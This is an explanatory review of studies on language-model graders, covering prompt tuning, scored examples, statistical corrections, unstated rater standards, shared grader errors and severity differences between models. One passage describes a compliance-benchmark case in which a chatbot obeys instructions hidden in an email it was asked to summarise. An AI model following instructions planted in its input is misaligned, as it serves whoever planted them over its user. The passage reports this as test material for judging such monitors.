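DSPy had a higher error than the single rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Dev and colleagues suggest overfitting, meaning that the tuned prompts suited the synthetic data but not the real responses. Their results for criteria decomposition also fit this explanation. With two criteria of three subcriteria each, GPT-4.1 mini's error rose from 0.090 on synthetic essays to 0.142 on real ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 0.110 to 0.180.

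The synthetic essays may also have been easier to grade. Keeping only essays that two models scored the same would tend to remove borderline cases, where a grader is most likely to disagree with human raters. Part of the increase in error could come from this rather than from the tuning.

A more basic fault in the tuned essay prompt that the researchers published is that it asks for a score from 1 to 4, although the experts used 1 to 6. It also no longer describes what each level means, and all four of its examples have scores of 3 or 4. An essay that deserves a 6 can get a 4 at best, which is an error of 0.4. An optimizer could produce such a scale if the synthetic set contained few essays at levels 5 and 6. Anyone who compared the new prompt with the original rubric would notice the problem.

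The split-up essay rubric changed the standard less visibly. In the published version, structure and coherence make up 49% of the score and language only 8%, whereas the experts' rubric has no weights. The split-up rubric also scores the use of evidence "from source texts". But according to the instructions for the nonexperts, the essay questions don't require any source text and students should use their own reasoning and experience, so a student who did this well could lose points. A human reviewer checked the criteria and weights and made no changes.

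Dev and colleagues recommend using the single rubric by default and more complex designs only where there is evidence that they help. This is sensible, but the study doesn't show whether examples scored by people are worth adding, because the examples in the DSPy prompts came from the synthetic data and a model invented the ones in the metaprompted rubric.

### Examples that a model scored

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 reached the same verdict on pairs of similar answers when they swapped the order. Adding three sample comparisons to the prompt, one won by the first answer, one won by the second and one tied, raised the share of consistent verdicts from 65.0% to 77.5%. The examples did not clearly improve agreement with people, and the longer prompts cost four times as much.

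GPT-4 had written the sample verdicts, so they added no information about what people prefer. The sample tie may also have led the grader to call more ties. Both answers in each test pair came from the same model, and sometimes even people couldn't tell them apart. Calling more ties on such pairs makes a grader more consistent without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested examples with a newer model, GPT-5.4. They used 1,753 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with four responses, one of them correct. The grader scored every response from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if it scored the correct one higher than all the others.

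One experiment gave the grader a scored response to a different question as an example. The "high" version used a correct response, the "low" version an incorrect one, and the paired version one of each. In the cross-category version, the example came from another type of task, so a grader might get a maths answer before scoring a response about safety.

| Addition to the prompt | One call per response | Average of eight calls |
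|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High example | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One high and one low | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Cross-category example | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| One-sentence criterion, no example | 74.7% | 83.6% |

With one call, the examples raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points, but each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points. With eight calls, the gain disappeared. Eight calls cost 5.0 times as much as one call without an example, or 5.6 times as much with the low example. The one-sentence criterion, which told the grader what to focus on for each type of task, cost less than the low example (5.3 times as much as one call) and was more accurate. Adding the low example to that criterion gave 82.6% accuracy, slightly worse than the criterion alone.

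Ties probably explain part of this pattern. With one call and no example, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie, which counts as a failure. Averaging eight calls reduced the share to 4.5%, so much of the improvement could come from breaking ties. An example that spreads out the scores a little might also break ties, in which case it would add little after averaging.

GPT-5.4 had also scored the examples itself, so they could help it use the scale more consistently but couldn't show it how people score. That may be why an example from an unrelated category worked about as well as one from the same category. The trial is therefore good evidence against adding examples that the grader has scored, but it provides little evidence about examples that people have scored.

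### A small trial with human labels

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, added human-labelled examples to the prompts of four small models that monitor chatbots for compliance with European rules on AI and data protection. For each response, the graders answered four yes-or-no questions about one of five criteria, such as privacy or transparency. With five examples per criterion, agreement on 44 cases rose by 11.8 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, 8.3 for Phi-4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral 7B.

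Average agreement for the fourth model, Qwen3 1.7B, fell by 0.2 points, but agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection (whether a response obeys instructions slipped into the input) and fell by 30 points on human oversight. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the examples had made no difference to this model.

These changes are hard to interpret because the set is so small. Dussert estimates a margin of error of about 30 points for a single criterion, and was the only annotator. Reordering the four questions had effects of a similar size. One new order lowered Phi-4-mini's agreement by 11.2 points overall and by 25 points on privacy.

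The test cases may also overlap with the examples. There are 25 examples, five for each of five criteria, and the collection has only 49 cases. If the examples came from that collection, at least 20 of the 44 test cases were also in the prompts, which would inflate the gains.

Part of the improvement might come from better use of the answer format. Dussert found that small models sometimes wrote that a response failed to state its limitations and then returned "true", which meant compliant. This resembles Claude Haiku's mistake on criterion C31. A few solved cases would show a model which answer indicates a violation, even if they taught it nothing about privacy or oversight.

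### Using human labels to correct the scores afterwards

Human labels can also be useful outside the prompt. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, 2025) used 20 to 320 labels to fit a statistical correction to the scores of six graders. They tested the correction on 1–5 ratings from BigGen Bench and on users' choices between pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena.

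The method first finds the probability that the grader gives to each possible score and converts these probabilities into a single number, z, on a continuous scale. It then uses the human labels to estimate where people draw the lines between levels. In its simplest form, the model is

P(human score ≤ k) = σ(αₖ − z/β)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), αₖ is the boundary above level k, and β stretches or compresses the grader's scale. Suppose that the fitted boundaries are −1, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, that β is 1, and that an answer has a z of 2. The probability of a human score of 2 or lower is σ(−1.5), or 0.18, and the probability of 3 or lower is σ(0.5), or 0.62. A 3 therefore has a probability of 0.44 and is the most likely human score, even if the grader itself would have given a 4.

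In both datasets, the correction was more accurate than the graders' raw scores, and its predicted probabilities were closer to how often people gave each score. The researchers report that putting human-labelled examples in the prompt performed poorly by comparison.

The comparison somewhat favors the correction. Two of the three measures assess probabilities, which the correction fits directly to human labels, while a grader given a few examples still has to estimate how often people use each score. The BigGen Bench training and test sets also share no questions, so any examples from the training set would have concerned questions other than the ones being graded.

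### What could explain the different results

The trials measure different kinds of improvement. The simple correction applies the same boundaries and the same β to every answer, so an answer with a higher z always gets a higher predicted score. It can fix a grader that is too lenient, but it can't move a good essay above a bad one that the grader prefers. Huynh and colleagues measured only the order of the essays, so GPT-4o's gains there must have come from something this correction can't do. A developer whose grader ranks outputs well but scores them too high should probably spend the labels on a correction, while one whose grader ranks them badly has more reason to try examples. (A later section covers correcting an overall pass rate.)

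Model strength probably matters, but weaker models don't always gain more. Three of Dussert's four small models gained more than GPT-5.4 did, as expected if weak graders have more room to improve, but the smallest gained nothing overall. On the essays, GPT-4o benefited more than the open model Llama. In Lail and Markham's trial, the low example didn't help GPT-5.4 mini either when they averaged eight calls (79.0%, compared with 79.2% without it).

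An example is also more useful if it settles a question that comes up in the item being graded. In one of Dussert's cases, a user asks for a summary of an email that tells the assistant to talk like a pirate. The chatbot talks like a pirate, and this is labelled a violation even though it is harmless. A grader given this case can apply the same label when a chatbot follows other harmless instructions hidden in a document. A maths answer with a score of 8 would not help it grade those responses, and neither would a safety answer about an unrelated request.

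The order of the examples could also account for some of the variation, but none of these four trials tested it. In the study of Austrian essays, scores drifted toward the score of the most recent example. The tuned RAND prompt ends with two essays that scored 3, which could pull scores down in the same way. Regrading a sample with the examples shuffled would show whether this happens.

Finally, a developer who tunes a prompt on a few labels can easily mistake luck for improvement. If ten prompts all agree with people 75% of the time and the developer tests each on 40 labelled outputs, chance alone gives each result a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or 6.8 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average appear about 10 points better than it is. With 400 labels, the figure is about 3 points. Prompts tested on the same outputs share many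 of their errors, so the real effect is smaller, but an optimizer may also try far more than ten prompts, which makes it larger. A developer with only 40 labels is safer comparing two or three prompts chosen in advance and checking the best one on outputs not used to choose it.

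## Rating standards that the raters knew and the rubric left out

An optimizer that tunes a prompt on synthetic data can't supply an unstated standard, because only the human raters know it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch gave two kinds of models the same criteria for nine sets of human-rated items. Seven of the sets have ordered score levels, and on six of those, all five graders in the main analysis scored lower than the raters on average. The graders also tended to make the same mistakes. Unstated standards could explain much of this, but no experiment in the study tests that explanation.

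### The models and the items

A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of permitted answers and returns a probability for each answer. Unlike a language-model grader, it writes no text. The study covers two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three fast, low-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The five graders in the main analysis are three language models and Jev, which counts as two. Jev Choice picks the most probable level, while Jev Score takes the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities, and rounds it. The researchers added the Decider later and analyzed it separately.

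Two of the nine sets have yes-or-no criteria. The other seven have scales of three to five levels and contain essays, chatbot conversations and answers to questions. In most of those seven, the label is the raters' average score rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up.

All the models read the same text for each criterion, without scored examples. The raters had each dataset's original instructions, but the researchers adapted the criteria for the seven datasets with ordered levels. They compared their version with the raters' instructions for only one of the seven, so if a rule seems to be missing from the other six, the researchers may have dropped it when they rewrote the criteria.

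### What "some errors" means in a learner's essay

The largest gap is on ELLIPSE, a collection of about 6,500 essays that English learners in grades 8 to 12 wrote in US state tests (Crossley, Tian and colleagues, 2023, *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*). Two trained raters scored each essay. Rao and Callison-Burch used 258 of the essays, with scores from 1 to 5 on six traits. Of the human labels, 36.3% were 4 or 5, but none of the five graders gave a 4 or 5 more than 4.2% of the time. The graders matched the label exactly on 13.4% to 29.8% of scores, whereas the two raters matched each other on 51.4%.

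The grammar scale shows how this could happen, because its levels differ mainly in how common errors are: "throughout" at level 1, "many" at level 2, "some" at level 3, "minimal" at level 4 and "few or no" at level 5. Suppose a 400-word essay has eight mistakes. A rater who knows to compare it with other learners' essays, and has just marked a stack with 30 mistakes each, might call that "minimal" and give it a 4. Someone who doesn't know the comparison group and has a native speaker's essay in mind might see "some" errors, or even "many", and give it a 3 or a 2. Both would be following the rubric's wording.

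In one case, both human raters gave an essay a 2 for grammar, while all five language-model graders gave it a 1. Gemini explained that the essay had "pervasive errors" in "virtually every clause". The rubric doesn't specify how many errors separate "many" from "throughout", but the raters could have learned this from training on similar essays.

The graders did much better on cohesion, where the levels name things a reader can find in the essay, such as transitional words and references that connect ideas:

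| Trait | Two raters, exact match | Five graders, exact match with the label | Graders' average distance below the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 45.3% | 35.8–44.6% | 0.52–0.62 levels |
| Grammar | 50.4% | 0.4–19.0% | 0.99–1.95 levels |

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines severity as a rater's systematic tendency, but on these essays the same grader could be more than twice as severe on one trait as on another. A single correction for all six traits would therefore leave some scores too low or make others too high.

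HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, shows a similar contrast. Jev Choice and the three language models agreed with the human labels more on verbosity (weighted kappas of 0.58 to 0.69) than on correctness, coherence and complexity (at most 0.33). Rating verbosity also involves a comparison, between the detail in the reply and the detail requested in the prompt, but the grader has both texts.

These contrasts are consistent with a missing standard but don't establish one, because the traits differ in other ways. For example, Jev Choice's accuracy on the six essay traits rises exactly with the length of the criterion sentence, even though the lengths differ by at most nine words. Six traits are too few to separate the effect of length from the effect of what each trait's levels describe.

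Most of the gap on ELLIPSE comes from the graders scoring lower than the raters. When the researchers raised every grader's scores by one level, the five graders' exact agreement with the raters rose to between 46.8% and 59.6%. Their weighted kappas were still 0.31 to 0.48, compared with 0.50 between the raters, so the graders also differed from the raters in how they distinguished stronger essays from weaker ones. The researchers chose the shift using the same essays they tested it on, so the improvement would be a little smaller on new essays.

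### One criterion and two comparison groups

USR allows a more direct comparison. It has human ratings of replies in two collections of conversations, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat, and the graders used the same rubric text for "engaging" on both. A reply reaches the top level if it is "very interesting or presents an interesting fact". The table covers Jev Choice and the three language models.

| | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
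|---|---|---|
| Share of raters' scores at the top level | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| Graders' average distance below the label | 0.01–0.31 levels | 0.73–1.03 levels |
| Exact agreement | 55.6–63.4% | 16.9–26.7% |
| Exact agreement after adding one level | 34.7–47.2% | 69.5–80.0% |

The same change helps on one collection and hurts on the other. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the raters judged how interesting a reply was relative to the rest of its collection. A PersonaChat reply about someone's dog might seem interesting beside a lot of small talk, but a grader given only that reply might rate it as dull.

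The difference may have other causes. The description of the top level may suit Topical-Chat replies better because it mentions facts, which those replies draw on. Raising scores by one level on a three-level scale also moves many of them to the top, where 63.3% of the PersonaChat labels already are. The same change raises even an individual rater's agreement with the others from 61.1% to 80.0%.

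### Rules inferred from the labels

Some of the unstated rules look more like annotation habits. One USR criterion is whether a reply makes good use of the fact supplied with the conversation. In three of the Topical-Chat conversations, the fact field contains only the placeholder "_nofact". The raters marked the criterion as met for all 18 replies in these conversations, apparently because there was nothing to use. Jev marked it as unmet for 16 of them. A developer could remove this disagreement by adding one sentence to the rubric on how to rate replies when no fact is supplied.

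In FED, a set of chatbot conversations, raters scored whether the system "is able to recover from errors that it makes". They could answer "not applicable", and most who did so noted that the system had made no error. The label is the average of the other answers, so it probably reflects how well the system recovered according to raters who thought it had made an error. That isn't quite the same as the criterion. Jev Choice scored eight of these conversations and wrongly answered "No" for all of them.

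In other cases the graders may have been right. LFQA contains answers to everyday questions, and its top level for factuality is for answers that are entirely accurate. Raters gave that level to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. All five graders rated it "partially accurate", and the language models pointed out the false claim. Rao and Callison-Burch treat this as a habit raters have of giving the top level to answers with errors, but perhaps the crowd workers didn't notice the mistake. Teaching a grader to reproduce these labels would make it worse at checking facts.

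### The same mistakes in different models

On all seven sets with ordered levels, Jev Choice and the language models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The figures below are average weighted kappas. The last column compares each rater with the average of the others.

| Set | Two graders | Grader and label | Rater and other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
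| FED, single replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED, whole conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| LFQA | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

A difference between the first two columns doesn't by itself mean that the graders are bad. If raters disagree a lot, their labels are noisy and no grader can match them closely. On four of the sets, the graders' kappas with the labels were higher than the raters' with one another. This comparison favors the graders, because the labels average one more person's ratings than the raters' own targets do. By this measure, the graders fall short of the raters most clearly on ELLIPSE.

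To check for shared mistakes, the researchers took Jev Choice's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets, for a total of 84. The three language models scored the same items, and 96.0% of their 252 scores matched Jev's wrong answer. Severe graders will sometimes make the same mistake by coincidence, so the researchers also calculated the match rate to expect, which was 50.3%. They based it on how often each language model gave that wrong score to other items with the same criterion and label.

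Of these errors, 72 come from sets with several raters' scores, and 62 of those are on items where the raters disagreed, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. Disagreement between raters doesn't seem to explain the repeats on HealthBench, the set of medical replies. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts there, when 10 were expected, even though the physicians had agreed on 11 of the 12 items. However, most HealthBench items have only two physicians, and the sample left out ties, so the physicians' agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

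Larger models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Replacing a small grader with a more expensive one may therefore bring little improvement on these items.

### Why a second grader or a vote adds little

Suppose three graders are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as one grader.

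The votes in the study were closer to the second case. The median score of the three language models never beat the best of the four individual graders (Jev Choice and the three models), and on ELLIPSE it was 12.8 points worse. All four graders were wrong on 64.0% of the ELLIPSE scores, so even someone who always knew which one to trust could get only 36.0% right. The graders' agreement with each other isn't a good substitute for human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* similarly found that clearer rubrics raised consensus but not agreement with people.

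Another arrangement lets one grader keep the scores it is confident about and sends the rest to a second grader. On the items it sends on, the combination gives the second grader's own scores, so it can't do better than the second grader there. Its whole advantage over using the second grader alone is

gain = k × (a₁ − a₂)

where k is the share of items that the first grader keeps, and a₁ and a₂ are the two graders' accuracies on those kept items.

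On HelpSteer2, for example, one version used Jev for 85.5% of the scores and Gemini for the rest. Jev was right on 54.5% of its share, but Gemini would have been right on 56.1% of it. The combination was therefore about 0.855 × (56.1 − 54.5), or 1.4 points, less accurate than Gemini alone. Gemini did far better than Jev would have on the remaining scores, but Gemini alone would have given the same scores there.

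When Jev graded first and one of the small language models graded second, no combination beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test items. A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a different design didn't ensure that.

### Other explanations, and a model that matched the raters

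Rao and Callison-Burch list several explanations besides unstated standards. All the graders may read the words too literally, or they may have learned similar habits from similar training data. They may also be reluctant to give top levels, and some apparent errors may come from disagreement among the raters. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Rater noise probably does not explain the disagreement on ELLIPSE, because noise would scatter errors above and below the labels, and 99.5% of Jev Choice's errors are below. The graders were also not severe everywhere. They passed too many replies when judging whether a reply was understandable, and on some HelpSteer2 replies, all five gave coherence scores above the label.

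The researchers' wording might also have made the graders harsh on ELLIPSE. They added a sentence to each trait describing level 5 as "native-like facility", a phrase the original rubric uses only for the top overall score. A grader that compares a ninth-grader's essay with native writing could be following this sentence. The prompt would then have stated the wrong comparison group rather than omitted one.

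The Decider's results are the main evidence against the simple explanation that graders disagree with raters because they lack information. The Decider received the same texts without examples, but the version that averages the levels matched the ELLIPSE labels on 51.0% of scores, close to the 51.4% match between raters. Its weighted kappa of 0.42 was lower than the raters' 0.50, and it put only about 11% of scores at the top two levels, but it still came much closer than the others. ELLIPSE isn't in its published list of training sources, and the researchers can't explain the result. Perhaps it learned how people usually use such scales from the hundreds of thousands of labelled examples in its training.

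The rounding of labels exaggerates the gap for all the models. The two raters' average fell halfway between levels on 46.8% of the ELLIPSE scores, and the researchers rounded all of these up. The individual raters put only 25.4% of their scores at levels 4 and 5, not 36.3%. Rounding the halves down changes the results considerably:

| Grader | Exact agreement, halves up | Exact agreement, halves down | Average difference from the unrounded mean |
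|---|---|---|---|
| Jev Choice | 13.4% | 29.1% | −1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% | 28.6% | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% | 29.6% | −0.93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% | 57.6% | −0.54 |
| Decider, most probable level | 47.1% | 62.3% | −0.23 |

The choice of rounding nearly doubles Gemini's agreement, so it could lead a developer to quite different conclusions about the model. The last column is a better measure of severity because it doesn't depend on rounding. It shows that Gemini still scores half a level low and the other three models in the main analysis score about a full level low.

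The researchers propose two tests. The first is to regrade the essays with a sample essay for each level and a grammar scale that names visible features and leaves out "native-like". The second is to give the original criterion text to people with no rater training. If they also score the essays about a level too low, the text is missing something. If they score like the trained raters, the problem is more likely in the models. The second test is probably more decisive, because sample essays could also correct a habit the models learned in training.

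For the other sets, the researchers suggest grading with the raters' original instructions instead of the adapted texts. This would show how many of the apparent rules were already in those instructions.

### Human labels that mix two qualities

Sometimes a label doesn't measure what its criterion describes. HelpSteer2 defines a correct reply as one that includes all the relevant facts and has no factual errors. Over the 90 replies in the study, the correctness labels correlated at 0.94 with separate labels for overall helpfulness. The graders' weighted kappas with the correctness labels were only 0.16 to 0.30.

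The correlation alone doesn't prove that raters confused correctness with helpfulness, since a reply full of errors usually isn't helpful. But Jev Choice declined to score eight replies for correctness, and most of these have hardly any facts to check. One reads "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." The annotators had no way to decline, and six of the eight replies have the top correctness label. For replies like these, the annotators were probably scoring the overall quality of the answer more than its factual accuracy.

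A grader that checks facts carefully will agree poorly with such labels. A rule that always gives each HelpSteer2 criterion its most common level matched 60.0% of the labels, more than any of the five graders in the main analysis, although its kappa is zero. Similarly, on LFQA, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer matched 68.1% of the labels, and no grader did significantly better. Before repairing a grader, a developer should check whether the labels for one criterion mostly follow another criterion or the source of the answer.

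### Learning the raters' practice from their scores

If nobody can write down the raters' standard, a grader might still learn it from enough of their scores. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tried this with soft prompt tuning in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a short series of trainable vectors in front of the text. These vectors occupy word positions but don't correspond to real words.

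The researchers used FairBotBench, a set of conversations between customers and shop chatbots. Three people scored each reply from 1 to 5 on bias, toxicity and personalization. For each criterion, the researchers trained 32 vectors, P, on 9,615 replies to minimize

L(P) = −Σ log p(human score | P, rubric and conversation)

The loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the score that people gave. The researchers then tested the result on 1,941 other replies. They used four small open models, two Qwen and two Llama, and compared tuning with a short rubric to tuning with the longer guideline that the raters had received.

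For toxicity, the raters' guideline alone raised agreement with the human scores (Krippendorff's alpha) from −0.398 to 0.757 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and from −0.539 to 0.644 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. On bias and personalization, it raised agreement for some models and lowered it for others.

A large part of the gain on toxicity could come from the line in the guideline that describes 1 as the worst score and 5 as the best, rather than from subtle standards. Under the short rubric, the grader rates "toxicity" from 1 to 5, but a 5 means that the reply isn't toxic. Llama seems to have partly reversed the scale, since flipping its scores raises alpha from −0.539 to 0.391.

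Tuning beat the short rubric for all 12 combinations of model and criterion, and it beat the guideline too. The larger Qwen model agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria. But the GPT models had only the short rubric, so they might have done better with the guideline. The researchers used test-set results to choose which of two starting points to report for each tuned model, which slightly favors tuning. Repeated runs gave similar improvements in most cases.

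Two further tests suggest that the vectors contain information about the task. When the researchers trained vectors without rubric text, the larger Qwen model did slightly better than with the rubric, although it was also restricted to answering with one of the five digits. The larger Llama model did worse, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. The toxicity vectors also improved scores on ToxiGen, a separate collection of short texts, where the best tuned model reached an alpha of 0.619. This improvement makes it unlikely that the models had learned only how often FairBotBench raters use each score.

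Janusko and colleagues can't tell how much the vectors learned about the meaning of the criteria and how much about the scale, and a developer can't find out by reading the vectors. The people responsible for a rubric can object to a written rule such as "ignore spelling", but they can't review 32 vectors. The method also needs human scores, and the study doesn't test how well it would work with a few hundred scores instead of several thousand.

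A grader trained on human scores can also learn any faults in them. The Decider's training data include HelpSteer2 labels, and the Decider's weighted kappa with the correctness labels was 0.49, compared with 0.18 to 0.30 for the three language models. If those labels partly measure helpfulness, the Decider may have learned to predict helpfulness and may be no better than the language models at finding factual errors.

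## Twelve graders marking the same student essays: severity and halo

On the ELLIPSE essays, most graders scored lower than the human raters, but some were much more severe than others. In an independent preprint from August 2026, a researcher measured such differences on a larger scale by having 12 language models mark the same student essays, then comparing the models with one another and with people. The most lenient and most severe graders were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation alone would have missed the difference in severity.

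### The essays and the graders

The audit covers 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 are in Portuguese and come from *Essay-BR* (Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura, 2021), a collection of essays that high-school students submitted to two Brazilian websites for correction. The sites follow the criteria of ENEM, the national exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. The five criteria are formal written Portuguese, keeping to the topic and genre, choosing and organizing arguments, linking them with suitable language, and proposing a solution to the problem. Each is worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, so the maximum total is 1,000. One essay on COVID-19, for example, scored 160, 160, 120, 160 and 120, for a total of 720.

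At least two reviewers mark each Portuguese essay in the exam, but the audit has only one human score for each, so these essays can't show how much two people would differ. The other 1,400 essays are in English, come from four ASAP assignments and have scores from two trained raters.

The graders were six Claude models, three of Amazon's Nova models, two Llama models and one Qwen model. Each marked every Portuguese essay three times at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so only 11 models marked the English essays. The audit took about 110,000 requests and cost about $460. The researcher registered the main hypotheses in advance, and two of them were wrong.

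### How the rater model separates severity from quality

A low score can mean that the essay is weak, that the criterion is hard, or that the rater is severe. The many-facet Rasch model, which testing specialists developed for human raters, estimates these influences separately. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied the same kind of model to summaries. For two neighboring score levels, it has the form

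log(P(higher level) / P(lower level)) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty

The last term allows some steps on the scale, such as the one from good to excellent, to be harder than others. If the right-hand side is zero for a certain essay and the levels 120 and 160, the rater is equally likely to choose either level. For a rater who is one unit more severe, the odds of 160 against 120 fall to e⁻¹, or 0.37, so they choose 160 27% of the time when deciding between the two.

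Fitting the model means finding the values for essays, criteria and raters that make the actual scores most probable. The model is essential when raters mark different essays, because a rater with a low average may have received a weak batch. In the audit, every grader marked all the Portuguese essays, so simple averages also work. The researcher checked that both methods put the graders in the same order of severity.

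### Similar correlations, very different scores

The table shows seven of the 12 graders. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Grader | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
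| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their averages differ by 149 points. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of all 12 and one of the largest errors. The full spread of 219 points is about 44 points per criterion, more than one level on the ENEM scale.

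Severity matters most when someone uses the scores uncorrected, for example to decide who passes. The researcher also tested whether it misleads developers who rank graders by weighted kappa. He or she estimated each grader's offset on half of the essays, subtracted it on the other half, and compared the rankings before and after. Sixteen pairs of graders changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and randomly shuffled offsets often produced reversals of up to about 0.107. The study therefore provides no good evidence that correcting for severity changes which grader looks best. It could have missed any effect smaller than about 0.11, which is large given that the graders' kappas range only from 0.18 to 0.38.

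### Comparison with trained raters

On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained raters differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the assignment. The 11 graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because a larger group usually has a wider range. The researcher therefore also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the graders as for the raters.

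The human figure could still be too low. ASAP labels its two sets of scores "rater 1" and "rater 2", but large testing programs usually divide essays among many people. If each label covers a team, differences between lenient and severe individuals would mostly cancel out. The audit would then show that two teams of trained raters are much more consistent than the graders, which is less surprising than the same result for two individuals.

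All 11 graders scored below the raters on all four English assignments, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays but scored 19% below the raters on the English ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader will be equally severe on a new exam.

Language models aren't always severe in other studies, either. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, 12 of 18 open models gave lower average scores than the human raters, and the rest gave similar or higher ones. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 differed by about a third of a point on a 6-point scale. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports relatively small differences from human scores in both directions. Both of its Gemini models were harsher than the human graders on the ninth-grade exam but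 not on the twelfth-grade one.

### How the wording of the rubric affects severity

The researcher tested whether the graders' severity ranking depended on the exact wording of the rubrics by having them use an independently written paraphrase of each one. In Portuguese, the rankings under the original and paraphrased rubrics had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, above the researcher's preset minimum of 0.8. In English, tau was only 0.56. If there were no ties, about 5% of the pairs of graders switched order in Portuguese and 22% in English.

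A claim like "Claude Haiku 4.5 is the strictest grader of English essays" may therefore be true for only one version of the rubric. The paraphrase had less effect on how far apart the graders were. On the first English assignment, the graders' average scores spanned 33% of the scale with the original wording and 26% with the paraphrase.

Asking for one overall score instead of five criterion scores also changed how severely the graders scored the same essays. Depending on the grader, the change ranged from 0.79 standard deviations harsher to 0.41 more lenient. A developer who switches from analytic to holistic scoring should measure severity again.

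### Severity that depends on the quality of the essay

In the rater model, a severe grader is equally severe on weak and strong essays. On average, the graders in the Portuguese data scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This looks like compression, meaning the graders keep their scores too close to the middle.

But some of this pattern would appear even with perfect graders. An essay can reach the top fifth because it is good or because its human rater scored it generously, so a second, independent score will tend to be lower. This effect is called regression to the mean. For the English essays, the researcher reduced it by sorting the essays with one rater's scores and judging the graders against the other's. Compression then remained on two assignments, disappeared on a third and reversed on the fourth, which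 consists of long narratives.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found that language models strongly compressed the marks for 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10, the marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. Each assignment had a single human mark, so noise in the human marks probably accounts for part of the compression. Telling the models not to compress their marks didn't make any of them more accurate, and it made Claude significantly worse.

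### New model versions

Developers often replace a grader when its maker releases a newer version. The audit includes five such changes, all on the Portuguese essays:

| Change | Shift in average score | Correlation with the human score | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
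| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, equally good students would have scored 133 points lower in the second year, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. A developer who tracked only the correlation would have thought the new version was slightly better.

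Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to the researcher's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while kappa stays the same. Tracking kappa can therefore reveal a change in severity, but not its direction.

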